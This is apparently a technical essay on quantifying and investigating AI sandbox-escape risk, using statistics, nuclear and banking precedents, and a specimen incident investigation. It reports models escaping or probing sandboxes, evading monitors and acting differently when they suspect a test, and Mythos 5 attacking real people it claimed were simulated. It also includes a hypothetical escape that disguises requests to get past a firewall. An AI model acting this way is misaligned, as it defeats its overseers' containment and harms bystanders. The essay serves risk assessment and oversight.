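Developers may instead point to a sandbox's record. If it has held for a very large number of runs, its failure rate must be fairly low, and a short derivation shows how low.

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each run, and suppose that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

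(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. At 10,000 runs a month, that would take two and a half years. The true rate could be far lower, so the developer can't tell from a clean record whether the sandbox is very good or just good enough.

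At 20,000 runs a year, the specimen declaration would be hard to support with this evidence alone. A clean year would give an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700, which is 15 times the declared limit for minor escapes. To support the limit of 1 in 2 million for serious escapes, the developer would need 6 million clean runs, or 300 years of testing. The specimen uses 90% confidence instead of 95%, but this only changes the 3 in the formula to 2.3.

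A run also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If monitoring catches half of all escapes, 300,000 apparently clean runs provide only as much evidence as 150,000 runs with perfect detection, and the upper bound on the escape rate doubles. Runs with neither monitoring nor later log review provide no evidence that containment held.

The developer can learn much more by testing each step separately. In the worked example, only 1% of runs test the boundary, so 300,000 ordinary runs contain about 3,000 tests of the sandbox. A red team could make 3,000 deliberate attempts instead. If the sandbox stopped them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 1,000 attempts, the figure in the example. If monitoring detected all of 60 staged escapes, that would support a miss rate below 5%. The developer could estimate how often models test the boundary by reviewing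 10,000 ordinary runs. If it found 100 attempts, the rate would be between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

This takes about 13,000 runs, whereas directly supporting the example's overall rate of one undetected escape in 2 million runs would take 6 million clean runs. But it also requires assuming that the red team's attempts are at least as good as the model's own and that the staged escapes resemble real ones. Multiplying the results assumes that the failures are independent, and separate tests would miss a shared server that could cause them to happen together. Combining the results can also lower the confidence level. If each of three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%.

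Feakins and colleagues would not accept a clean record as the main argument that a system is safe. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that crash-free test flights are only one step in showing it. They criticise AI researchers for arguing that a model is safe to release because tests at the end found nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a sandbox's developer should be able to explain why it holds as well as how often it has held.

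### Runs that share a cause

The rule of three assumes that runs fail independently and with the same probability. Runs in the same sandbox are not independent, because one configuration mistake can affect all of them. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. A misconfiguration had connected those evaluations to the open internet, although Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

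Suppose a developer has 300,000 clean runs, spread evenly over 30 configurations of its sandbox. Those runs may be good evidence about the 30 configurations, but they count as only 30 trials when estimating the chance that a new configuration has a hole. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on that chance. Running each of the old configurations another 10,000 times would not lower that bound.

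Shared causes also change what an expected number of escapes means. In the worked example, the developer expects 1.2 escapes a year. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one escape in a year is 70%, so the developer should plan for an escape most years. Suppose instead that 0.1% is the chance that the sandbox has a hole all year, and that every attempt would get through it. The expected number is still 1.2, but it comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,200 escapes. The developer will probably never see an escape, but could face a very large failure. This is why the specimen declaration counts escapes with the same cause as one event.

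Communication between agents has a similar effect. If agents can exchange messages or leave files for one another, the first to find a gap may pass it on, so one failure makes the next more likely. A record of 300,000 runs contains at most 300 independent trials if the agents can communicate in groups of 1,000. If no group had an escape, the upper bound on the probability of an escape would be 1% per group. A record of agents working alone would be even less useful, because it contains no examples of agents combining what they have found.

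### Runs with different models

A clean record also becomes weaker evidence when a new model arrives. The old runs tested the sandbox only against the old model, and a more capable one may find flaws that its predecessor could not. A developer could discount the old runs to account for this. If each run of last year's model counts as a tenth of a run, 300,000 clean runs become 30,000, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The size of the discount is a judgement, so the developer should record why it chose a tenth instead of, for example, a hundredth.

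Two runs of the same model may also differ in their safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two Anthropic products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. A long record without containment failures for Fable would be weak evidence about Mythos, and even weaker evidence about a test in which staff have removed the remaining safeguards.

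A model also changes during training. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since its business is testing AI models and it was seeking closer access to developers when it wrote the paper. The statistical point still holds, because clean runs of the final version are not a sample of earlier versions' behavior.

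### What the Mythos sandbox rates measure

Anthropic has published measurements that appear directly usable in the calculation. It deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that two recent models, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, did so in 3.1% and 3.3% of scenarios, and that the earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39%.

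Anthropic deliberately made this sandbox weak, so the 3.1% is not the chance that Mythos 5.2 would escape from a properly built one. The 1% in the worked example is the share of ordinary runs in which a model tests the boundary. The 3.1% can't replace it, because ordinary runs may seldom offer the same opportunity.

The measurement is closer to a conditional probability of how often the model uses something outside the sandbox when it is within reach. A developer could separately estimate how often such opportunities arise and multiply the two. If one came up in one ordinary run in 50, then at the published rates Mythos 5.2 would take it in about 0.06% of all runs and Mythos 5 in about 0.8%. Someone would still have to establish the one-in-50 figure from the developer's own logs and check that the test scenarios resemble the opportunities that occur there.

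The rates are more useful for comparing models. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is nearly 13-fold, far too large to be sampling error in a test of any reasonable size. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% may well be noise, because even with 1,000 scenarios the margin of error on 3.1% would be about 1.1 percentage points either way. A developer that has calculated its risk for Mythos 5.2 and then plans to run Mythos 5 in the same sandbox should expect many more attempts and revise the estimate before starting.

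A lower rate of attempts doesn't guarantee a lower risk. Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. A model that is better at finding flaws may succeed more often when it tests a boundary. If a new model made a tenth as many attempts but each was ten times as likely to work, the expected number of escapes would be the same. The developer therefore has to measure both the attempt rate and the success rate again for each model.

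The monitoring figure needs the same treatment. *Technical primer* (UK AISI, 2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood efficacy and limits. In UK AISI's simulated sandboxes, recent models escaped without triggering an alert in a much larger share of their attempts than earlier models did. A 5% miss rate measured on last year's model could therefore be a large underestimate for this year's.

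### Models that suspect a test

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's findings from examining new models before release. In one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

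If the model suspects it is being tested, the upper bound from the rule of three could be much higher. Suppose a developer has 1,000 clean test episodes, which would normally give an upper bound of 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and the developer can't rule out that this made it more careful, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Those 40 give an upper bound of about 7%.

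The same doubt applies to a measured rate. In the worked example, the model tests the boundary in 1% of runs. Suppose that figure came from a test where the model was suspicious in 96% of runs and made all its attempts in the other 4%. Its rate when it was not suspicious would be 25%, and the estimate would rise from 0.06 undetected escapes a year to 1.5. This is the worst case consistent with the two percentages, and the developer could check it by counting the attempts in each group of runs.

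The 96% does not show that awareness of a test changed what the model did, since a model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it, and carry on as before. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to an effect. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored how far the model's awareness of a test was connected to what it did. According to the LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

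These percentages don't show how awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is what the calculation needs most. As cheema objects, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of that change. To correct a rate of 1%, a developer would need to know not only that awareness influenced 43% of transcripts, but also whether the model tested the boundary more or less often in them.

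Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test may cross a boundary it would otherwise have respected. In UK AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation.

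The experiments also complicate that explanation, because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer calculating containment risk should still count an attempted escape if the model thought the target was fake.

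The published awareness figures can't be read as a trend either, because they measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in 29% of transcripts. The 43% counts only cases in which awareness was linked to a choice, and the 96% comes from one of UK AISI's own tests. A developer that wants to use such results should measure awareness in the same test it uses to estimate its rate of boundary attempts, and report that rate separately for episodes in which the model did and didn't suspect a test. If the two rates differ widely, the developer can use the higher one in the calculation until it knows why.

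## What can one failure tell us about the declared number?

Suppose a model escapes from a sandbox, monitoring misses it, and the developer finds out only when a stranger complains. In the worked example, the developer expected this to happen about once in 17 years. The developer may blame bad luck, and a critic may say the number was wrong. One failure is consistent with either explanation, but an investigator can calculate how well it fits each.

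### How surprising a failure should be

When many runs each carry a small, independent risk, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one failure is:

1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The rate multiplied by the exposure is the expected number of failures. At 0.06 failures a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−0.06), or 5.8%. If 100 developers correctly declared this rate, about six would have at least one failure in the first year, and about 45 would within ten years.

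A failure in the first year therefore doesn't refute the declared rate. But the 5.8% is the chance of a failure assuming the declared rate is right. To estimate how likely the rate is to be right after a failure, an investigator also needs to know how likely a failure would be if the rate were wrong, and how plausible it was beforehand that the rate was wrong.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

Without monitoring, the rate in the worked example rises from 0.06 to 1.2 undetected escapes a year. The chance of at least one in a year rises to 70%, which is 12 times the chance with monitoring.

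Suppose that, before the failure, the investigator would have put the chance that monitoring was off at 20%, perhaps because it had been off in one in five earlier spot checks. This starting figure is called the prior. Out of 1,000 such sandboxes, 200 would have no monitoring, and 140 of those would have a failure within a year. The other 800 would have working monitoring, and about 47 of those would have a failure. Of the 187 sandboxes with a failure, 140 had no monitoring, which is 75%. Bayes' rule does the same calculation with probabilities:

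(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.058) ≈ 0.75

With a prior of 5% that the declared number was wrong, the same failure raises that probability only to 39%. Two investigators can therefore agree on all the facts of an escape and still disagree about whether the number was probably wrong. They should state their priors and explain how they arrived at them.

| What happened in the year | Chance monitoring was off, from a 20% prior | Chance monitoring was off, from a 5% prior |
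|---|---|---|
| No failure | 7% | 2% |
| At least one failure | 75% | 39% |
| Two or more independent failures | 98% | 91% |

The middle row applies when the investigator knows of one failure but not whether there were others. If a full review shows that there was exactly one failure all year, the 20% prior rises only to 62%, because a sandbox without monitoring would quite often have had more than one.

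The calculation also considers only two possibilities. If the investigator adds a third, that monitoring shared a server with the sandbox (0.17 undetected escapes a year), and gives 20% priors to both this and monitoring being off, the probabilities change. After one failure, there is a 68% chance that monitoring was off, a 15% chance that it shared a server, and a 17% chance that the declared rate was right. An explanation that nobody has thought of gets no probability, however well it fits.

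In this example, the investigator could check the logs to see whether monitoring was running. The 75% is a reason to check, but intact logs should count for much more than the calculation. Bayes' rule is most useful when nobody can check the suspected flaw directly, for example because the developer has already rebuilt the system.

Bayes' rule can also revise the rate itself. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, describe a method that treats an estimate as if it were a certain amount of past experience. Applied to a sandbox, the revised rate would be:

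(failures observed + *s* × declared rate) / (years observed + *s*)

Here *s* is the number of years of experience that the declared estimate counts as. One failure in the first year raises an estimate of 0.06 to 0.15 if *s* is 10, but only to 0.07 if *s* is 100. A developer that wants its estimate to change little after a failure needs good evidence for it beforehand. Touzet and colleagues want developers to update their risk models with incidents, and this formula is a simple way to do that.

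### A loose number is harder to refute

Now suppose the developer had declared that it would accept up to 0.7 undetected escapes a year. The investigator compares that limit with the 1.2 a year expected without monitoring. At 0.7 a year, the chance of at least one failure is 50%, so a failure is only 1.4 times as likely without monitoring. One failure raises the 20% prior to about 26%, and two or more independent failures raise it only to 35%.

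A developer can therefore protect itself from being proved wrong by declaring a high number, such as a 50% chance of an undetected escape every year, but everyone can then see beforehand that it accepts that risk. An investigator who finds a failure consistent with the declaration should report how many failures would have been inconsistent with it.

A few early failures can discredit a very strict number. When Boeing certified its 787 aircraft, it estimated that a lithium-ion battery would overheat and vent less than once in 10 million flight hours. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, three batteries overheated in less than 250,000 hours. At the declared rate, the expected number was at most 0.025. The chance of at least one event was about 2.5%, and the chance of three or more was about 1 in 390,000.

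The Japanese investigators also found that the fault tree they received did not assess the risk of heat spreading through the battery. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, the American report on one of the events, attributed it to a short circuit in one cell whose effects spread to neighbouring cells. It found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of such a fault and that the FAA had not noticed this omission. The statistics showed that the number was wrong, but investigators had to examine the design to find out why.

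### Ways to miscount

These calculations assume that the failures are independent. As in the specimen declaration, 40 agents that leave a sandbox through the same hole count as one failure. Two escapes a week apart through the same unrepaired flaw aren't independent either, so they don't justify the 98% in the table.

The number of agents that escaped is still useful evidence about monitoring. If monitoring misses 5% of escapes and judges each agent separately, the chance that it misses three in a row is 1 in 8,000. Missing 40 in one incident strongly suggests that monitoring was off or that all the agents had found the same way around it.

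Undetected failures make the count too low, and the flaw under investigation may itself hide them. Suppose that switching off monitoring also stops the sandbox from keeping logs, so that only one in ten escapes is ever discovered. The developer would then learn of 0.12 escapes a year without monitoring, compared with 0.06 if monitoring works and every escape it misses is found later. A year with no known failure would lower the 20% prior only to 19%, instead of 7%.

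Nuclear engineers have also had difficulty counting failures. *Comments on "WASH-1400"*, a journal letter from around 1981, assumed that no light water reactor had ever had a core melt. The core of a light water reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted in 1979, but engineers had not yet been able to look inside. Public records are also incomplete. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) found 54 accidents of all sizes in the United States, where the rate in other countries would have predicted about 15. They could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or whether Americans reported more of them. Similarly, a developer that searches its logs thoroughly may appear to have a worse sandbox than one that doesn't.

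Exposure may have grown since the declaration. If the developer in the example had carried out 30,000 runs a month instead of 10,000, it should have expected 0.18 undetected escapes a year with working monitoring. A failure would then raise the 20% prior to about 60%, not 75%. The per-run estimate might still be right, but if the developer had promised no more than 0.06 a year, it would have broken that promise by tripling the number of runs.

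A count of escapes also doesn't measure how bad they were. Under the specimen declaration, if the true rates are at their limits, the chance of a minor escape during the year is 18% and the chance of a serious one is 1%. An investigator who records either as "one escape this year" would miss that a serious escape is much stronger evidence against the declaration. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, puts the cost of Three Mile Island at about $1 billion and that of Fukushima at about $100 billion, though both involved a core melt.

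Finally, investigators can make almost any failure look improbable by choosing which event to calculate the probability of after they know what failed. If a developer has 20 sandboxes, each with a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 64%. An investigator who looks only at the sandbox that failed would think a 5% event had happened.

The choice of period has a similar effect. If the sandbox in the worked example fails in its third week, the chance of a failure in that particular week was about 1 in 870 at the declared rate, but would have been 1 in 44 without monitoring. The evidence therefore favours the flaw by a factor of about 20, not 870. A declaration written beforehand limits these choices by fixing the event, the unit and the period.

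### The reactor accident record

Nuclear power has both declared accident rates and a record long enough to compare with them. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) makes this comparison for three reactor designs that companies were building or planning to build in India. The probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) for these designs predicted core damage between once in 10 million and about once in 1.4 million reactor-years.

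By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counted eight core-damage accidents in that time, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, two at Saint-Laurent in France, one at Greifswald in East Germany and three at Fukushima. Even at the highest of the three predicted rates, the expected number of accidents over the same period was about 0.01.

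Raju assumed that accidents follow a Poisson distribution and used Bayes' rule, starting from a prior in which every accident rate was equally likely. This gave probabilities between 10⁻³¹ and 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate was as low as predicted. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the highest of these probabilities rises to only 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Raju warns against taking these figures literally, since they depend on simplifying assumptions, but argues that no reasonable assumption would make the predictions plausible.

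This test's weakness is that none of the eight accidents happened in the three new designs. For the predictions to be right, the least ambitious of these designs would have to be about 700 times as safe as the average reactor in the record. Raju also tried a model in which reactors steadily become safer and still got a probability of at most about 10⁻¹¹ for core damage. But that model assumed safety had improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors, which nearly rules out the companies' claims from the start. The record makes a 700-fold improvement hard to believe, but it isn't direct evidence of how often a new design will fail.

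An older prediction is easier to test. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years for American plants. The table compares several accident counts with that estimate. The last column gives the Poisson probability of at least that many accidents, assuming the estimate was right for every reactor counted.

| Who counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 |
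|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lévêque, all grid-connected reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 3 billion |
| Raju, each Fukushima reactor separately | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Raju, Fukushima once | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting, Fukushima once | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 145 |
| Apostolakis, United States only | 1 | 3,839 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 6 |

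The same prediction can look clearly wrong or consistent with the record, depending on how we count accidents. Raju counts the three Fukushima meltdowns separately because each reactor contributes its own years of operation to the total. Rose and Sweeting count them as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Raju's choice is reasonable for estimating how many reactors melt down, but the Poisson calculation assumes that accidents are independent, so counting the three meltdowns separately exaggerates the evidence against the prediction.

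The other differences come from definitions. Lévêque includes early reactors such as Enrico Fermi 1, an experimental design that Raju leaves out. Rose and Sweeting leave out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald but include a 1967 accident at a British power reactor. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that no authoritative and complete public list exists to settle such disagreements.

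Counting four accidents, Rose and Sweeting calculate a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s central estimate lies outside this interval, but the top of its stated range, 1 in 4,000, lies inside. On this stricter count, the central estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors, though the study's range included plausible rates.

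The last row comes from *Beware of the Assumptions* (Apostolakis 2014), a talk in which an NRC commissioner rejects this kind of test altogether. The test requires past and present reactors to be exchangeable, meaning that an accident at one is equally good evidence about any other. Apostolakis argues that they are not, because regulators and companies made major changes after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Similarly, four American presidents were assassinated in 211 years, a yearly risk of 1.9%, or 48 times that of a firefighter, but few people would use that figure for a modern president.

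PRAs for 61 current American reactors give an average of 4.7 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,839 reactor-years is about 16%, so the one accident in the US record is compatible with the PRAs. Apostolakis says that PRAs are meant to inform decisions, not to predict the future.

The argument from exchangeability is right about forecasts, but people could use it to excuse any estimate. If every accident leads to changes, and every change makes the accident irrelevant, then no accident can count against the current number. People can also study how large the improvement is. Rose and Sweeting found that the yearly rate of known incidents and accidents per reactor fell from 1 in 100 in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. That is only a factor of 2.5, and a second list of incidents showed no clear trend. Severe accidents may have become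 rarer faster than minor ones, but there are too few of them to tell.

After a sandbox escape, an investigator can judge the developer's declared number separately from the safety of the repaired sandbox, two questions that the nuclear debate often combines. The escape may be weak evidence about the repaired sandbox because the developer has fixed the flaw, but it is still full evidence about the number declared for the old one.

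How much one accident changes a forecast also depends on how much weight older experience gets. By Rose and Sweeting's count, Fukushima was the world's fourth core melt, so it raised a simple average by a third. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* used a model that doesn't treat accidents as independent, and found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk for the next year tenfold. Since AI models and sandboxes change much faster than reactors, a developer has good reason to give recent failures extra weight.

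Investigators can sometimes find the error in an estimate without relying on accident counts. Lévêque reports that a Japanese research institute put the yearly chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at Fukushima below 1 in 50,000. Historians had identified six major earthquakes on that coast since the year 869, all probably above magnitude 8, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1 in 200. Anybody could have compared those figures before the 2011 accident. Lévêque recommends combining the calculated risk with the historical record.

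Raju also suggests checking whether companies act as if they believe their own numbers. Indian law limits the compensation for a nuclear accident to about 25 billion rupees. If a reactor's core melts once in 10 million years, insuring it for that amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year. But reactor suppliers refused to accept even limited liability. They may have feared that a future government would ignore the limit, so their refusal doesn't prove that they distrusted the estimate. An AI developer that declares a very low risk could likewise ask an insurer for a price.

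### Scoring many declarations together

Investigators often can't test a single declaration at all. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that any practical reactor will have at most one core-damage event, so nobody can observe that reactor's frequency of core damage. Similarly, if a developer rebuilds a sandbox after every escape, each version has at most one escape. But if a developer makes many declarations, investigators can check its calibration as they would an expert's.

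Bank supervisors already do this. Each day, a bank that uses its own model of market risk estimates a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors then count the days out of 250 on which the bank lost more than it estimated. These days are called exceptions, and an accurate model should produce two or three. *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, by the Basel Committee, an international group of supervisors, puts banks with up to four exceptions in a green zone, those with five to nine in an amber zone and those with ten or more in a red zone. Banks in the amber and red zones have to hold more capital.

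The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off separates accurate models from inaccurate ones well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models that were wrong by a factor of two. In the amber zone, supervisors therefore ask the bank for more information before they act.

An AI developer that made 40 declarations over several years, each giving a 5% chance of failure, should expect two failures. Under the same rules, the amber zone would start at four failures and the red zone at nine. The test is weak, because a developer whose true risk was 15% each time would still have a 13% chance of staying in the green zone. But it can detect large errors that no single declaration would reveal. If the declared chances differ, the scorer can add them up and compare the total with the number of failures.

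The total can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a developer declares a 5% risk for each of 40 sandboxes. Thirty are very safe, with a true risk of 0.1%, and ten are poor, with a true risk of 15%. The true risks imply about 1.5 failures in all, close to the two implied by the declarations, even though the developer declared only a third of the true risk for the poor sandboxes. The scorer should therefore also check groups of similar sandboxes separately. The score must include every declaration the developer made, or the developer could leave out its worst ones.

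Ten sandbox failures caused by the same software flaw count as one failure here too. But the score should count all ten if they had different direct causes, even if the same team's constant overoptimism led to all of them.

A bank's holdings change during the day, so a large loss may come from new trades rather than an error in its risk model. Supervisors therefore require one test using the bank's actual results and another using the results it would have had with unchanged holdings, and they use the higher count of exceptions. An AI developer could record whether each failure happened under the declared conditions or after somebody had changed them. Too many failures under the declared conditions would suggest bad estimates, while too many after changes would suggest poor control of those changes.

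Most developers will have too few declarations for this, especially if the risks they declare are small. A developer with ten sandboxes, each with a declared risk of 1%, would need 25 years to reach the 250 observations in the banking test. Banks have the same difficulty with loans that almost never default. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) suggests pooling data with other banks, combining similar categories, and comparing the average estimate for a whole portfolio with what happened. If an estimate is still too unreliable, a bank can use the upper end of the estimate's range. AI developers could also pool their declarations if they defined an escape the same way.

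Severe failures are so rare that even pooled data will include too few to study directly, but investigators can test how often smaller failures become severe. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats severe accidents as the few lesser incidents that escalated, so each lesser incident provides information about severe ones. The specimen declaration's estimates imply that about 1 in 26 escapes will be serious or worse. If those estimates were right and a group of developers using them had five unrelated escapes, the chance that two or more would be serious or worse would be about 1.4%. Two serious escapes out of five would therefore be good evidence that the developers had underestimated how often an escape becomes serious, even if they had expected about five escapes.

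## How should investigators judge the process behind the number?

After one failure, statistics can rarely prove that a declared number was wrong, and they can't explain why it was. An investigator therefore has to find out how the developer arrived at the number and what staff did as conditions changed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still nascent in AI safety. Ajeya Cotra of METR worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A dated declaration with defined events would supply such claims for containment.

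### Reconstructing what the developer knew

Suppose a developer is testing models under the specimen declaration for Cyber Environment A. In September 2027 a model escapes through the server used to download code, finds a stranger's password and reads a private database. This is a serious (band 2) event, which the developer had estimated would happen once in 10 million runs, and it had carried out 14,000 runs.

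The investigator should first obtain the safety case as it stood before the escape, preferably from the outside auditor, and check it against the published hash. The investigator also needs the fault trees, test results and internal estimates behind the numbers. The developer must preserve the logs, the network settings and the model itself, because staff will want to repair the sandbox within days.

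Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers are supposed to keep developing a safety case until they retire the system, so a good one will have several versions. A version history shows an investigator when staff changed an assumption. The investigator should judge the version that was in force when the run began. If staff update the document without saving old versions, they could correct it after an escape and nobody would know.

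The next step is a timeline of what happened and who knew about it:

- **2 August:** An engineer moves monitoring to a slower server, and alerts start to take three hours instead of ten minutes. The staff responsible for the declaration don't know.
- **20 August:** A model gets the download server to request a page from an outside address. A firewall blocks the request. Staff log the attempt and close the report the same day.
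- **11 September:** A model disguises a similar request as a code download, and the firewall lets it through. Forty minutes later the model finds the password.
- **12 September:** The owner of the database complains.

The investigator should treat what the engineer knew as known to the developer, since passing on such facts is part of the process being examined. The investigator should also build the timeline from dated records before interviewing anyone, because hindsight bias may affect what people remember.

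The investigator then traces the path from the model's first attempt to the harm, noting which safeguards failed and which held. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, recommends reconstructing the inputs, tool calls and intermediate decisions as well as the harmful result. Language models can help with the volume of material. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a 2024 demonstration by Mylius that used them to infer candidate causes for a fault tree from incident reports. An investigator would still have to check each candidate against the logs.

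### Comparing the failure with the safety case

With the path established, the investigator can make five checks:

| Check | Main records | Finding in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the safety case include this path? | Fault trees, red-team plans | Only in part. It covered misuse of the download server, but not requests disguised as downloads. |
| Did its assumptions hold? | Dated configuration records | No. Alerts took three hours, and the declaration assumed ten minutes. |
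| Were the safeguards running? | Uptime logs, results of routine tests | The firewall was. Monitoring was on, but too slow to stop the theft. |
| Did exposure stay within its limit? | Run counts | Yes. The developer had used 14,000 of its 20,000 runs. |
| Did staff escalate earlier warnings? | Incident reports, messages, minutes | No. Nobody told the people responsible for the declaration about 20 August. |

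Because the assumption about alerts was false, the estimates lapsed on 2 August under clause 7 of the specimen, and testing should have stopped then. The developer had therefore never accepted the risk of the run in which the model escaped, whatever the results of the other checks.

### Indicators that would have caught the slow alerts

Alerts were slow for 40 days, and nobody responsible for the declaration noticed. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, uses safety performance indicators to prevent this kind of oversight. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines one as a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to correct the argument. In the example, staff could have staged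 an escape every day and timed the alert against a ten-minute threshold. The first test after 2 August would have shown that alerts were too slow.

The time an alert takes is a leading indicator, meaning it can give warning before any loss, while a count of past escapes is a lagging indicator. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024).

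A single accident doesn't always cross a threshold. If a company's risk tolerance for driverless cars allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, one such incident does not invalidate the safety case. The company has to look at the whole fleet's history to see whether the incident fits that rate or is part of a trend. For the specimen declaration, a sensible threshold might be two unrelated minor escapes in a year.

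A claim can also be false even when every indicator linked to it looks normal. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for losses that occur when no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. If an investigator finds such a loss, the company was measuring the wrong things or its safety case left out a path to that loss. Ratiu and colleagues also consider the objection that no set of indicators could be sufficient for a complex system in a changing environment. Their paper analyses the reasoning behind the standard and does not test it on real vehicles.

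When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company should look for the root cause and respond. It might revise the safety case, change the system, restrict how people use it or, in an extreme case, ground the whole fleet. An investigator can therefore ask for records of every crossing in the year before a failure and check what staff did about each one.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

The blocked request of 20 August was a precursor, an event that completed part of the path to an accident. The NRC has analysed precursors at American reactors for decades. The review group led by Harold Lewis recommended this in 1978, and an inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident called for systematic evaluation of operating experience. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

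If an event that could start an accident has occurred, such as a loss of outside power, analysts treat it as certain and calculate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage, called the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was broken but nothing started an accident, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. A significant precursor therefore carries at least as much risk as ten years of operation at the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year.

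The analysts adapt a risk model of the plant to match the event. They first calculate the risk without counting on any repairs by the crew, then consider what the crew could have done. They also look for overlapping faults. For instance, suppose a backup generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked at any time since the previous test. If the other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, those five days need a separate calculation because neither generator was available.

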